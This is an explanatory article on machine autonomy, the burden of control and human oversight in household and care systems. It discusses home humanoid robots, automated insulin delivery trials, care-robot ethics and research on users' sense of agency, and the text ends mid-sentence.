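# Autonomy and the loss of human oversight in household and care systems

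## What these systems are and what overseeing them involves

Household and care systems are machines and programs that do domestic or caring work in a person's home, such as heating rooms, ordering groceries, cleaning, giving medicines and detecting falls. For most of their history, people operated them directly by turning a dial or pressing a button. Many now act without an instruction for each step, which is their main attraction because nobody has to supervise them. The worry is that someone who no longer operates a machine may also stop watching it, so a mistake that a glance would have caught can continue for hours or weeks.

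When a device takes over a task, people may also stop overseeing the work, depending on the device and the people around it. Devices differ greatly in what they decide on their own.

### What the systems decide alone

A learning thermostat decides fairly little. It records when the occupants turn the heat up or down, infers a schedule and sets the temperature itself. *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025), a survey of AI in the home, cites Google's Nest thermostat as an example of a shift from devices that wait for a command to devices that act without one.

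Software agents can do a wider range of tasks. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes a goal stated in ordinary words, breaks it into steps and uses other programs to carry them out. An agent with access to the lights, locks and heating can run the home. If it also has access to a payment card, it can buy supplies, choosing the shop, brand and quantity.

Automated insulin delivery for people with diabetes has much higher stakes, because too much insulin can kill. Clinicians have therefore tested these devices in kinds of trials that thermostats have not undergone. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts how the level will change, and a pump raises, lowers or suspends the flow of insulin. Most of these systems still need the wearer to enter meals, but nobody approves the small adjustments in between.

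Sensors that monitor frail people, such as motion detectors, door contacts and mats under the mattress, decide only whether an event warrants an alarm. They don't move anything or give medication. Their dangerous errors are missed alarms, such as when the software classifies a fall as someone sitting down and no one comes to help.

Home robots range from disc-shaped vacuum cleaners, which choose their own path across the floor, to humanoids that can in principle pick up anything a person can.

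A home may combine several of these. For example, a woman of 82 who lives alone might have a single system that dispenses her medicines, can switch off the cooker, orders her food and sends alerts to her daughter and a care company. Her daughter bought it and chose the settings with the company's installer. The dispenser follows a doctor's prescription, the cooker switch acts on a guess about what the woman has forgotten, the food orders spend her money, and the alerts determine who else finds out about her day.

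### Machine autonomy

Machine autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Automation is a broader term for a machine doing work that a person used to do, whether or not the machine chooses anything. A cooker that switches off after forty minutes is automated. A system also has a degree of autonomy if it infers from the time of day, the lack of movement and a resident's usual habits that she has gone to bed with a pan on the ring, and then turns the ring off. The two systems look the same to the resident because both turn off the ring.

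Roboticists use the word "autonomous" loosely. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers and found that 238 used it purely as a label. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of these meant roughly the same thing, which was how little the human operator intervenes while the robot runs. Kim and colleagues call this operational autonomy and distinguish five other forms.

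| Form of autonomy | What it measures | A case from the home |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How far the human operator stays out while the robot runs | A robot vacuum cleans a room with nobody steering it |
| Intentional | How far the robot itself works towards a goal | The vacuum heads for the floor it has yet to clean; a robot wandering at random has none |
| Shared | How far person and robot both work towards the goal | Someone carries the vacuum from room to room, and it cleans each one |
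| Non-deterministic | How much of the behaviour nobody specified beforehand | A robot starts with a destination and finds its own route |
| Cognitive | How far the robot reasons, learns and decides | A care robot works out whether a refused tablet warrants a phone call |
| Physical | How far the robot moves and keeps itself going | A robot plugs itself in to recharge |

The distinctions clear up some confusion about trust. One study that Kim and colleagues cite found that more autonomy raised people's trust in a robot, while another found that it lowered trust. The two studies probably used "autonomy" to mean different things. The one that found rising trust seems to have measured how little people intervened, while the other seems to have measured the robot's cognitive abilities. The taxonomy's inventors concede that they do not know how to measure non-deterministic autonomy, since a robot's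 program fixes its actions in any given situation. The difference between the forty-minute cut-out and the cleverer cooker switch is therefore one of degree.

The taxonomy's most useful feature for studying oversight is that it measures human involvement and robot involvement on separate axes. Older scales treated the two as shares of a fixed total, so 90% human involvement left 10% for the robot. With separate axes, both can be high, as in Kim and colleagues' example of a drone swarm that pursues its goals while an operator remains heavily involved.

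Machine autonomy is defined here by who directs a system's actions, so an autonomous system can still be supervised. A system that cuts the power to a cooker has the same machine autonomy whether the user's daughter watches every shutoff on camera or never looks. The usual definition describes autonomy as operation without continuous supervision or intervention by a human operator. Taken literally, that makes every autonomous system unsupervised, and whether autonomy erodes oversight would be settled by definition.

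Personal autonomy, which has little in common with a system's autonomy except the word, is a person's ability to run their own life by their own choices. Kim and colleagues find two main ideas in the philosophical and psychological literature on it: self-determination, meaning inner control over one's actions and choices, and independence from outside control. A person can have one without the other. The woman of 82 may have been glad to choose the dispenser and still depend on it every morning. Chandra and Navneet adopt a principle from AI ethics that they call "decide-to-delegate", under which people decide for themselves when to cede control and can always take it back, though in the flat the daughter made most of the decisions.

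### Home robots in late 2026

The boldest claims about autonomy in the home are about humanoid robots, but there are still few of them. Barclays estimates that 15,000 went into use in 2025, 90% of them in industrial settings, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

The best-known model for the home is NEO, from the American company 1X, which opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000 for early access. In the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) write that from the first day it can open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. Owners can also leave it a list of chores and come back to a cleaner home. 1X claims on its product page, *NEO*, that the robot works autonomously by default. On its order page, also titled *NEO*, the company promises only "basic autonomy for early owners" and, for complex tasks,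 an employee who supervises the robot remotely at scheduled times.

Press accounts suggest that NEO can do only basic tasks on its own. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives opening a door as a typical example and says such tasks are limited to about 30 seconds. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, says 1X blocks cooking entirely at first. It also describes one of the first press trials, in which NEO took more than a minute to bring a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. A person in a VR headset steered it throughout, so the trial is evidence about the robot's body and the remote link but not about what the software can do alone.

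A company can have many orders for a household robot before many homes have one. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published on 30 April, reported 10,000 bookings within five days of launch, but the company was giving its own staff priority for new robots, for development and testing in homes. It planned to deliver to some customers in 2026 and to others later. In the autumn, Market Business News still described the delivery dates as company plans, and not as evidence of widespread use in households.

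Tau Robotics sells cleaning visits by humanoid robots rather than the robots themselves. It has offered them in San Francisco since late July 2026, at $30 an hour and by invitation only. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, told KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* that a human operator and AI jointly control each robot, and that the company has eight robots, mostly for development. One trained operator stays with the robot for the whole visit. The robot seems less independent than CBS News suggests when it describes the operators as technicians who supervise the AI and step in when the robot gets stuck. Koch told CBS News that the robot cannot walk upstairs or decide where to vacuum, and that humans mostly direct where it vacuums. Because it needs this direction, it has little autonomy, however much of its arm movement the software produces.

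Both services involve what Kim and colleagues call shared autonomy. Tau's operator and software work at the same time, while NEO and its remote expert come closer to taking turns. 1X advertises that customers can come home to finished chores, whereas Tau requires an adult to stay home for the full visit and refuses any task that involves medication, as PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports.

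Figure, a Californian robot maker, offers better evidence of what a humanoid can do with nobody steering, though the evidence is the company's own. On 17 September 2026 Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced on X that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put robots to work there without any new training. The robots ran Helix 2.5, a neural network that Figure had first trained on Index, its large dataset of human behaviour. Their jobs were to collect 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels and make a bed. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) sets out the rules, which were fairly strict. None of the test toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the robot's training for the tasks. It had at most a minute per toy and three minutes per towel. A half-made bed counted as a failure, as did any run in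 which a person intervened for safety.

The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a commentary in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. A comparison model without the Index training completed 8.3% according to the commentary and 9% in most accounts. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the figures come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed, and that the robot is not on sale to consumers.

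If the figures are right, the comparison is good evidence that training on human behaviour helps a robot cope with an unfamiliar home, because Figure kept the task data, architecture and scoring the same for both models. The 56% success rate is harder to apply to daily life. The 183 failures all count the same, whether the robot folded a towel badly or somebody had to stop it before it hurt a person. The scoring rule also depends on someone being there to stop the robot, and a woman of 82 living alone may have nobody in the room who can.

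Since then Tesla has begun producing its Optimus humanoid in California, and Elon Musk has said that customer shipments could be ready next year (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 27 October). Estimates of when such machines will work without human help vary widely. Koch expects to phase out Tau's technicians around 2028 or 2029. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told CBS News that effective home cleaning would take another decade. Koch has a service to sell, and Goldberg spoke before Figure published its results, so neither date deserves much weight. Both estimates have to account for reliability. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* points out that building a robot to do a task once is much easier than building one to do it hundreds of times a day for years.

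### Oversight and who holds it

Human oversight means that someone monitors a system, judges what it does and can intervene. All three are necessary, but people can easily believe a system is under control when only one or two are in place.

Suppose the dispenser in the flat releases a blood-pressure tablet when the woman has felt dizzy all morning. The daughter's phone shows that the dose went out on time. She is monitoring in a sense, but she does not know about the dizziness, so she cannot tell that the tablet may be a bad idea. The care worker at the company would know what dizziness means, but he sees only alerts, and the system has sent none. The woman knows how she feels and can leave the tablet in its cup, but only if it occurs to her that the machine might be wrong.

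With the cooker, the gap is in the ability to intervene. She sees the ring go cold and knows she was simmering stock, so she can monitor and judge the situation better than anyone else. But if the settings allow only the daughter to restore the power, she cannot intervene, and the daughter is in a meeting. Oversight fails here even though these people together have everything it requires.

Manufacturers offer users controls, but controls over a device's data are easily mistaken for controls over its actions. Chandra and Navneet list user controls for eight common home products, and most concern information, such as muting a microphone, opting out of recordings, or consenting before the company shares footage. Their table deals mainly with privacy, so it surely understates what owners can switch off. Still, going through every privacy setting on a device does not show an owner how to stop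 it from acting.

The overseer is whoever has the task of overseeing the system. This may be the owner, the care recipient (the person the system looks after), a relative, a care worker or a remote operator (a company employee who watches or steers the machine from elsewhere). Tau's operator, for instance, sees the customer's rooms through the robot's cameras but hears nothing, because the company has disabled the microphones. Several people can have the task at once, and each may assume that another is doing it.

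This hardly matters with an ordinary thermostat, because the person who buys it also sets it and feels cold when it goes wrong, and so has both the means and the motive to correct it. An adult who wears an insulin pump is usually in a similar position, but a small child with the same pump relies on a parent to handle the settings. In the flat, the daughter bought the system, and a care worker with other clients reads its alerts and adjusts its schedules from day to day. The 82-year-old woman takes the tablets and eats the food. She is the only one of the three who is always there, but she may not have a login.

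## The burden of control and the case for handing it over

The case for autonomy in the home starts with the work that machines require from people. The control burden is the time, attention and skill a person needs to set up, instruct, check, correct and maintain a system. One person may do all of this for a robot vacuum cleaner, while at least five people share the work in the 82-year-old woman's flat.

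| Part of the burden | A household with a robot vacuum | The 82-year-old woman's care system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The owner maps the rooms and chooses a timetable | The daughter and the installer choose the settings, and a doctor writes the prescription |
| Instructing | The owner orders an extra run after a spill | The care worker adjusts the schedules from day to day |
| Checking | Whoever walks across the floor sees whether it is clean | The daughter reads her phone, the care worker reads alerts, and the woman looks at the tablet in the cup |
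| Correcting | The owner frees the robot from under a chair and sweeps up what it missed | The daughter restores power to the cooker, and the woman can leave a wrong tablet alone |
| Maintaining | The owner empties the bin and updates the app | The daughter or the care worker refills the dispenser and replaces batteries |

Buyers easily overlook the maintenance a smart home needs. In *The Automated Heart*, an essay on domestic technology, Hester (2024) counts software updates, devices that will not sync, workarounds and notifications among the new chores.

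Designers of autonomous software first set out to relieve users of both giving instructions and checking results. In a 1994 article quoted in Elon University's collection of predictions, the MIT computer scientist Pattie Maes objected that ordinary software made users start every task and monitor every event. Giving up these two kinds of work has different consequences. If a vacuum cleaner starts by itself on Tuesdays, its owner no longer has to give the instruction but can still look at the floor. If she also stops looking at the floor, she gives up part of her oversight, because people catch mistakes by checking and correcting the work. Reducing the burden of control can therefore also reduce oversight, depending on which part of the work the machine takes over.

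### Maes and Shneiderman

*Intelligent Software*, an article by Maes from the mid-1990s, begins with the video recorders around the world whose clocks blinked 12:00 because their owners had never learned to set them. Computers then worked by direct manipulation, meaning they did nothing until a person typed, clicked or touched something. Maes thought untrained people could not run ever more complicated machines this way and would have to delegate to software agents, which learn what a user wants and act on it while the user does something else.

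Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who had coined the term "direct manipulation", disagreed. He and Maes debated at two conferences, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Maes said that a computer used to hold only files that stayed where their owner had put them, but now connected to a network that changed constantly. The typical user was also no longer a professional, and people were using computers for more tasks. She argued that people delegate once their workload passes a certain point, as professors do to their students. She didn't think better controls would remove this need, since she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so.

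Kasbah, one of her laboratory's agents, shows that delegation can be quite narrow. It bought and sold second-hand goods for people at MIT. An owner could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, finish within two months and keep the price high until near the end. The agent then negotiated alone, but the worst deal it could make was a sale at $9.

Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. He wanted people to see the effect of each action immediately and be able to reverse it, because they could then answer for what they did. He also believed that users want the satisfaction of feeling they did the job themselves, but many people take no pride in chores such as vacuuming.

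Shneiderman made a better argument in one of his demonstrations. His laboratory had plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and the plot showed many late decisions. It also showed strange lines of points, which the researchers first took for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found that all the cases came from one county on one day, with the same drug charge, because the police had carried out a set of raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern. Similarly, a daughter who visits her mother to fill the dispenser might notice that her mother has lost weight, though no one asked her to check for that. If the dispenser filled itself, she might not have visited and noticed.

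Both speakers made concessions. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts out of sight as long as users can predict its effects, as a driver can predict what the pedal will do despite the engine controller's adjustments. Maes agreed that users must understand an agent and be able to bypass it, and she presented agents as an addition to good controls. She attributed much of the disagreement to his studying professionals with orderly data while she studied untrained people on a disorderly web. Households look more like her case, and smart-home researchers later took up the dispute, including Ball and Callaghan (2011) in *Perceptions of Autonomy*.

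However, when an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes said she had concentrated on problems where errors do little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. A wrong tablet, unlike a wrong web page, can put someone in hospital. Shneiderman added that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off automatic systems when they are unsure what those systems will do, even in emergencies where the automation might have helped. Complexity is a good reason to let software choose films, but it isn't enough to justify letting software look after a frail person.

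### The argument from staying at home

One such argument appeals to the interests of the person who needs care. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, examines it as a philosopher of technology. It has three premises:

1. People who depend on care gain autonomy if they can stay in their own homes for longer.
2. Machines can make this possible only if human caregivers do not have to supervise and control them permanently.
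3. A machine without permanent supervision will meet situations that call for a moral decision, so it needs some capacity to make one.

Care machines should therefore make some moral decisions themselves, mostly small, domestic ones. For example, a machine might have to decide whether to speak to a woman who has not moved from her chair for two hours, and how insistently, or whether to send her medical readings to a hospital all day long. Someone who fears a stroke might welcome both, but a person who values her privacy might unplug the machine.

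The first premise is plausible for people who want to stay at home. Misselhorn limits her proposal to people who are physically frail but can still make basic decisions about their lives, and she insists that nobody should have to use such a system. A woman who stays at home because her daughter decided she should, or because she cannot get a place in a care home, has not obviously gained any autonomy. She may also end up lonelier, since caregivers are sometimes an old person's only company.

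Some philosophers object that autonomy is the wrong goal for care, which always involves dependence. Misselhorn replies that it is patronising to dismiss old people's own wish for independence. She seems right, but it does not follow that machines would make them more independent. When she wrote, robot carers of this general kind existed only as prototypes, so nobody could test whether they kept people at home longer. More human carers could serve the same purpose, and Misselhorn suggests letting workers migrate to the countries that need them.

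The second premise depends heavily on the word "permanently". A machine that needs a caregiver beside it all day saves no caregiver's time. Tau's cleaning robots are in that position today, since each has its own operator. But supervision can also be occasional. A care worker could phone every evening, or a remote operator could join only for difficult tasks. The premise is a reason to end constant supervision, but not to end occasional checks like these.

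In Misselhorn's design, the user can override any decision at any moment, and the system regularly reports whether it is working and switches itself off if it becomes unsafe. This makes the care recipient the main overseer, but she may need the machine because she cannot reliably manage her own care. Misselhorn makes a good argument against having users steer care robots themselves, which is that such a robot could not remind them to take a medicine they were about to forget. Yet a person who forgets her tablet may also fail to notice that the machine has brought the wrong one, especially on the days when she most needs its help.

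A company employee could watch for such lapses remotely and give the reminders. This would solve the problem, but it would require the labour that the machine was supposed to save.

The third premise holds for a robot butler that does everything from lifting to entertainment, because nobody can list in advance every situation it will face. It is weaker for a machine with one job. Suppose a pill dispenser phones the daughter whenever her mother has refused a tablet three times. The dispenser makes no moral decision, because whoever chose three refusals over one made it months earlier, and the rule applies whatever the mother's reason for refusing. Misselhorn finds such rules too rigid and prefers a "moral avatar" that learns the user's own values. But a machine with a single measurable aim may need very little moral capacity to run for hours without a caregiver, and people with diabetes already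 wear machines that run this way.

### Automated insulin delivery

Managing type 1 diabetes without automation is one of the most demanding control tasks in a household. The body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so people have to measure their glucose, count the carbohydrate in each meal and work out each insulin dose themselves, every day for life. High glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, while low glucose can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours.

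A linked sensor, algorithm and pump can take over part of the burden of controlling glucose. According to Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, the algorithm most commonly forecasts glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead from its present level and rate of change. It compares the forecast with a target of between 87 and 180 mg/dL, depending on the system. The pump then adjusts the background flow of insulin or gives a tiny extra dose, often every five minutes. The next readings show the effect, and the cycle repeats.

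Most current systems use model predictive control. The software contains a mathematical model of how the body responds to insulin, uses it to compare possible doses, and picks the one with the best predicted result within fixed safety limits. The MiniMed 780G pump uses an older method called proportional-integral-derivative control. Its dose depends on how far glucose is from the target, how much error has built up over time, and how fast glucose is changing.

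Wearers still have to enter their meals because food raises glucose faster than insulin from a pump can lower it. Nearly all systems require the amount of carbohydrate, but the iLet Bionic Pancreas is set up with body weight alone and needs only a rough description of the meal.

Researchers usually judge these systems by time in range, the share of the day that a person's glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The table gives results from five randomized trials. Galeano and colleagues summarise the first four, and *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a review, describes the dialysis trial. In the dialysis trial, the system ran without meal entries. In every trial except iDCL, each participant used both treatments in turn.

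| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Gain in time in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| iDCL | 168 people aged 14 to 71, type 1 diabetes | Pump and sensor without automatic dosing | 11 points |
| ORACL (2022) | 30 people aged 60 or over, type 1 | Pump and sensor without automatic dosing | 6.2 points |
| Multinational trial of CamAPS FX (2022) | 37 people aged 60 or over, type 1 | Pump and sensor without automatic dosing | 8.6 points |
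| AIDE-T1D (2025) | 82 people aged 65 to 86, type 1 | Pump and sensor without automatic dosing | 8.9 points |
| Dialysis trial | 26 adults with an average age of 68, type 2 | Usual insulin therapy | 15.1 points |

AIDE-T1D is the most relevant to old people at home. A gain of 8.9 points means about two more hours a day in the healthy range. Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.57% to 1.58%, or roughly 37 minutes a day to 23, which matters at an age when a low can lead to a fall and a broken hip. Participants left the automatic mode on more than 95% of the time, and all of them chose to keep the system for a six-month extension. Galeano and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of five trials with 482 older people, which found a gain of 7.9 points and 84% lower odds of severe hypoglycaemia, a low so bad that the person needs help.

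People with type 2 diabetes and children also benefit. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 436 people on automated delivery and 350 on conventional treatment, and found a gain of 22 points, or more than five hours a day. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of randomized trials, found a gain of about 9 to 12 points in children, with the largest gain in the youngest.

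There is less evidence on burden than on glucose control, and better control does not prove that people have less to do. In the dialysis trial, most participants said they spent less time managing their diabetes. In a 2025 trial of 34 adults, listed by Galeano and colleagues, participants spent slightly more time in range with simplified meal entries (80.5%) than with precise ones (77.7%). If larger trials confirm this, many wearers could stop counting carbohydrates exactly, which is one of the most tiresome parts of the work.

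Other studies measure distress, the emotional strain of managing diabetes. Hadj-Abo, Gusy and Fleischhauer (2026), in *Comparison of AID users and non-users regarding glycemic control and diabetes distress*, surveyed 80 users of automated insulin delivery and 89 non-users and interviewed 12 of them. Users reported less distress on every scale, with the largest differences in feelings of powerlessness and in disappointment with their self-management. The interviews suggested that users had less to think about.

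However, nobody assigned these people to a treatment. About 58% of the users had a university degree, compared with 37% of the non-users, and the researchers recruited partly through online diabetes communities, which probably attract enthusiasts. About 94% of the non-users also wore a glucose sensor, so having a sensor does not by itself explain the difference. The pump still could, since two-thirds of the non-users injected their insulin with pens.

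*Transitioning to Omnipod 5®*, a study of adults before and after they switched to this automated system, also found less distress and less fear of low blood sugar, but no change in general well-being. Together, these results mean that automation probably relieves people of some worry about diabetes, but they give little idea of how many minutes a day it saves.

Maes restricted her agents to tasks where mistakes did little harm, and a wrong insulin dose can do serious harm. Handing over control works here anyway, for reasons that few household tasks share. Success is measured by glucose readings, which the sensor takes every few minutes, so the algorithm can detect its errors quickly. Each automatic dose is small, and safety rules limit it. An alarm sounds when glucose goes too low, and an adult wearer who hears it can eat some sugar. The algorithm also doesn't have to weigh competing values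 from minute to minute, because doctor and patient have already agreed on the target. A robot that must decide whether to disturb a silent woman in a chair has none of these advantages, including a sensor that could show five minutes later that it should have left her alone.

Even so, the pump cannot take back insulin it has already delivered. The loop also stops working if the sensor or the pump fails, and the wearer must then manage by hand. In the dialysis trial, the one episode of severe low blood sugar during the automated period came while the algorithm was not running. *Ageing well with diabetes*, a review of technology for older people, advises clinicians to keep in mind how to manage an emergency when pump delivery stops. Somebody therefore has to keep up skills that the machine makes unnecessary on most days.

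The trials also included few frail people or people with several illnesses, the groups whose care others would most like to automate. AIDE-T1D did include some participants with mild cognitive impairment, and the system was safe for them. But *Closed-loop systems*, a 2024 review, found no frail participants with significant cognitive impairment in the trials of people over 60, and called for studies of patients whose caregivers manage the diabetes. Good results in a fit 70-year-old who can restart her own pump do not show that the system would work as well for someone with dementia.

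### Does the burden shrink or move?

Critics of domestic technology doubt that machines save as much work as their makers promise. Coggins (2022), in *More work for Roomba?*, argues that household robots change housework without reducing the need for it. The owner of a Roomba robot vacuum no longer pushes a vacuum cleaner around, but she has to clear cables and clothes off the floor before each run, rescue the robot from between chair legs, and clean the corners it cannot reach. One study that Coggins cites found that owners often spent as much time on their floors as before. Some did not mind, because they felt sorry for the robot when it got stuck and watched its progress as entertainment.

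Coggins draws on the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who found the same pattern in older appliances. In the early nineteenth century, an American family ate stew cooked in a single pot over an open hearth. The husband gathered the wood, and the wife only had to stir the pot occasionally. The cast-iron stove could roast, boil and bake at the same time, but someone had to stand over it. Men no longer had to fetch wood, while women took on more complicated cooking and families came to expect cakes and several dishes. Later appliances also raised standards, and Coggins cites an estimate that American women's hours of housework stayed roughly level from 1924 to 1974.

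The same thing can happen in care. In Robohub's *Caring for robots* (2016), the sociologist Benjamin Lipp reports a retired roboticist's remark that designers of robots build a whole infrastructure to make them work. Lipp's essay is speculative, but the anthropologist James Wright saw the extra work during fieldwork in a Japanese care home that tried out a lifting robot, a robotic seal and a small humanoid. His book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) describes staff who had to move, start, supervise, clean and put away the machines on top of their usual work. They soon stopped using the lifting robot.

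One reply to the Roomba argument is that most of the household studies behind it date from 2006 to 2008, and newer robots avoid many of the obstacles that trapped the early ones. Total hours can also mislead. A family that does more laundry because it owns a washing machine also has cleaner clothes, and a lifting robot that saves no time may still protect a care worker's back. Coggins himself accepts that the extra work can be worthwhile if the household enjoys what it gets in return. Maes would add that people hate different chores, so someone who hates vacuuming may happily spend ten minutes picking up socks to avoid it.

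Automated insulin delivery is the best counterexample to the claim that automation only replaces one burden with another. Users still change sensors and enter meals, but in trials and surveys they mostly report less work and less worry overall. The difference is probably how much work there was to begin with. A robot vacuum replaces perhaps an hour of work a week, which its owner can easily spend tidying the floor and freeing the vacuum when it gets stuck. An insulin system replaces decisions that users had to make throughout the day and night.

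Even where the total burden falls, relieving one person can create work for another, as it did with the stove. Misselhorn notes that the intended users of her system usually lack the technical knowledge to set it up entirely by themselves. In the flat, the woman no longer has to sort her tablets, but her daughter now has to deal with notifications at work and the care worker has another screen to read. It is hard to say whether relatives gain overall. Galeano and colleagues cite one study in which automated insulin delivery moderately reduced caregivers' distress. Parents manage the pump for the youngest children, who benefited most in the trials, but the review of those trials lists rigorous measurement of the burden on families as a priority for future research.

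## Machine autonomy and the autonomy of the person at home

A machine can save someone work and still leave her with less say over her own life. If a system picks the 82-year-old woman's groceries, she no longer picks them. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, argues that it is too simple to assume she loses exactly as much autonomy as the machine gains, which the paper describes as a common view.

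The philosopher Formosa imagines an elderly woman, Sally, who cannot move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. A robot makes the tea and brings it to her, deciding for itself how to cross the room without spilling anything or stepping on the cat's tail. Sally could make those decisions herself if she steered the robot by remote control, but then she would have to put the novel down. She is better able to do what she wants when the robot has more autonomy.

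Formosa's other example is Sam, a businessman whose robot chooses his shirt and tie and orders a taxi without being asked, so that he arrives five minutes early for a meeting. Sam uses the time to read documents. Formosa counts this as a gain in autonomy too, because Sam has given up choices he cares little about and can do something he cares about more.

### What a robot can add and take away

These examples rest on a fairly demanding idea of personal autonomy. Formosa holds that autonomy requires worthwhile options, the skills and self-respect to choose among them, values that are really one's own, and other people's respect for one's choices. He lists three ways a robot could support autonomy and five ways it could harm it.

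| What personal autonomy needs | How a robot could help | How a robot could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile aims within reach | Sally gets her tea and keeps reading | The robot decides which phone calls its owner hears about |
| Skill and confidence in deciding | The owner spends the time she saves with a friend who encourages her | She asks the robot about everything and stops trusting her own judgement |
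| Choices that are really one's own | The robot delays an order that its owner gives in a rage | The robot presents information in an order that favours its maker |
| Security | None listed | A software update breaks the robot, and its owner can no longer do what she relied on it for |
| Respect from others | None listed | The maker uses the robot to sell an upgrade to an owner who is depressed |

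Formosa advises people to hand trivial decisions to robots and keep significant ones. He thinks parents lose some autonomy when a robot chooses their child's school, even if they agreed to it and the robot chooses well.

However, the importance of a decision depends on what else a person gets to decide. Formosa uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man alone in a dark pit who can choose only whether to eat, sleep, or scratch his left ear now or a little later. The man makes choices all day but has hardly any autonomy. Sam can give up choosing his tie because the rest of his day is full of decisions. For a woman who seldom leaves her flat, dinner may be one of the larger decisions of the day, so a grocery system that Sam would welcome could take away much of what she still controls.

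Sally and Sam are also fictional, and there is little evidence about real users. A review that Formosa cites found some signs that social robots reduce agitation, anxiety and loneliness in older people, but it found few good studies. Even if robots do make people less lonely, that doesn't show that they give people more control.

Formosa's terms for ways of handing a decision to a robot are useful for judging real devices. In an opt-in design, the robot acts only when the person asks, for instance by giving advice on clothes. In an opt-out design, it acts unless she stops it, for instance by calling the emergency services after a fall if she doesn't cancel the call within ten seconds. In a no-way-out design, she has no say. His example is a robot that regularly reports its location to the manufacturer whatever its owner wants.

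### Freedom from interference and running one's own life

In *Strangers in the Room*, Seymour, Binns and colleagues (2020) found that people use "autonomy" to mean two different things when they talk about their homes. They surveyed 120 British owners of smart devices, 20 for each of six kinds of device, and interviewed 15 people with some experience of them. In the interviews, participants arranged cards showing devices and their functions, then discussed four invented households.

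One man objected to a device that would learn his shopping habits and order his food. He said he might want something different this week, so the device would either order the wrong things or know too much about him. A woman thought automation could help people who can no longer keep track of time. Delegation seemed to threaten the man's autonomy but support that of the people she described.

Seymour and colleagues explain the difference using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive liberty. Negative liberty is freedom from interference, which the man wanted to protect at dinner. Positive liberty is the ability to take control of one's own life, which may require help. A single device can affect both. The automatic cooker switch in the 82-year-old's flat interferes when she is simmering stock, but it may also allow her to go on living there.

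The interviewees were more concerned about the autonomy of teenagers than about that of elderly relatives. They widely agreed that devices parents use to monitor teenagers could become too controlling. They were more willing to accept the same functions for elderly relatives, and thought the advantages outweighed the loss of autonomy. None of the interviewees was over 64, and Seymour and colleagues concede that participants justified devices for older adults with little thought for what those adults might object to. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what younger people fear for themselves than of what old people want.

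### How control feels

A person can also feel in control without being in control, or the reverse. The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked which kinds of household robot would weaken it. They showed 21 people a video of Stretch, a mobile robot with an arm, and described four versions of it. Participants imagined using each version and rated six aspects of agency from 1 to 5, such as how much control they would have and how responsible they would be.

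Yang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the average ratings:

score = 3.365 − 0.865A − 1.996T + 0.980AT + 1.250R

Here A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and otherwise 0. T is 1 if a third party programs or operates it, which includes the manufacturer of a fully autonomous robot. R is 1 if the participant trusts the third party. For participants who do not express such trust, the model gives these scores:

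| Robot | Acts autonomously | Third party involved | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user steers it | No | No | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, and it then works alone | Yes | No | 2.5 |
| It works alone on the manufacturer's program | Yes | Yes | 1.5 |
| A remote operator steers it | No | Yes | 1.4 |

Third-party involvement lowered the sense of agency more than twice as much as autonomous action did. The interaction between the two was positive and cancelled the effect of autonomy when a third party was involved, so users felt about equally little control over a robot steered by a stranger and one running a company's program. If the user fully trusted the remote operator, the agency score for the remotely steered robot rose to 2.6, about the same as for a robot the user had taught herself.

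Yang and colleagues conclude that teaching the robot preserves much of the user's sense of agency. This is true compared with the two lowest-scoring robots, but the midpoint of the scale is 3, so a score of 2.5 still means people leaned slightly towards saying they would not have agency. The descriptions also differed in more than who programmed the robot. Participants read that they could use a controller to take over the robot they had taught whenever its behaviour dissatisfied them. They read nothing similar about the fully autonomous robot, which might also start chores that nobody had requested. Some of the advantage of teaching the robot may come from being able to override it.

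In the second part of the study, participants ranked the four robots for different tasks:

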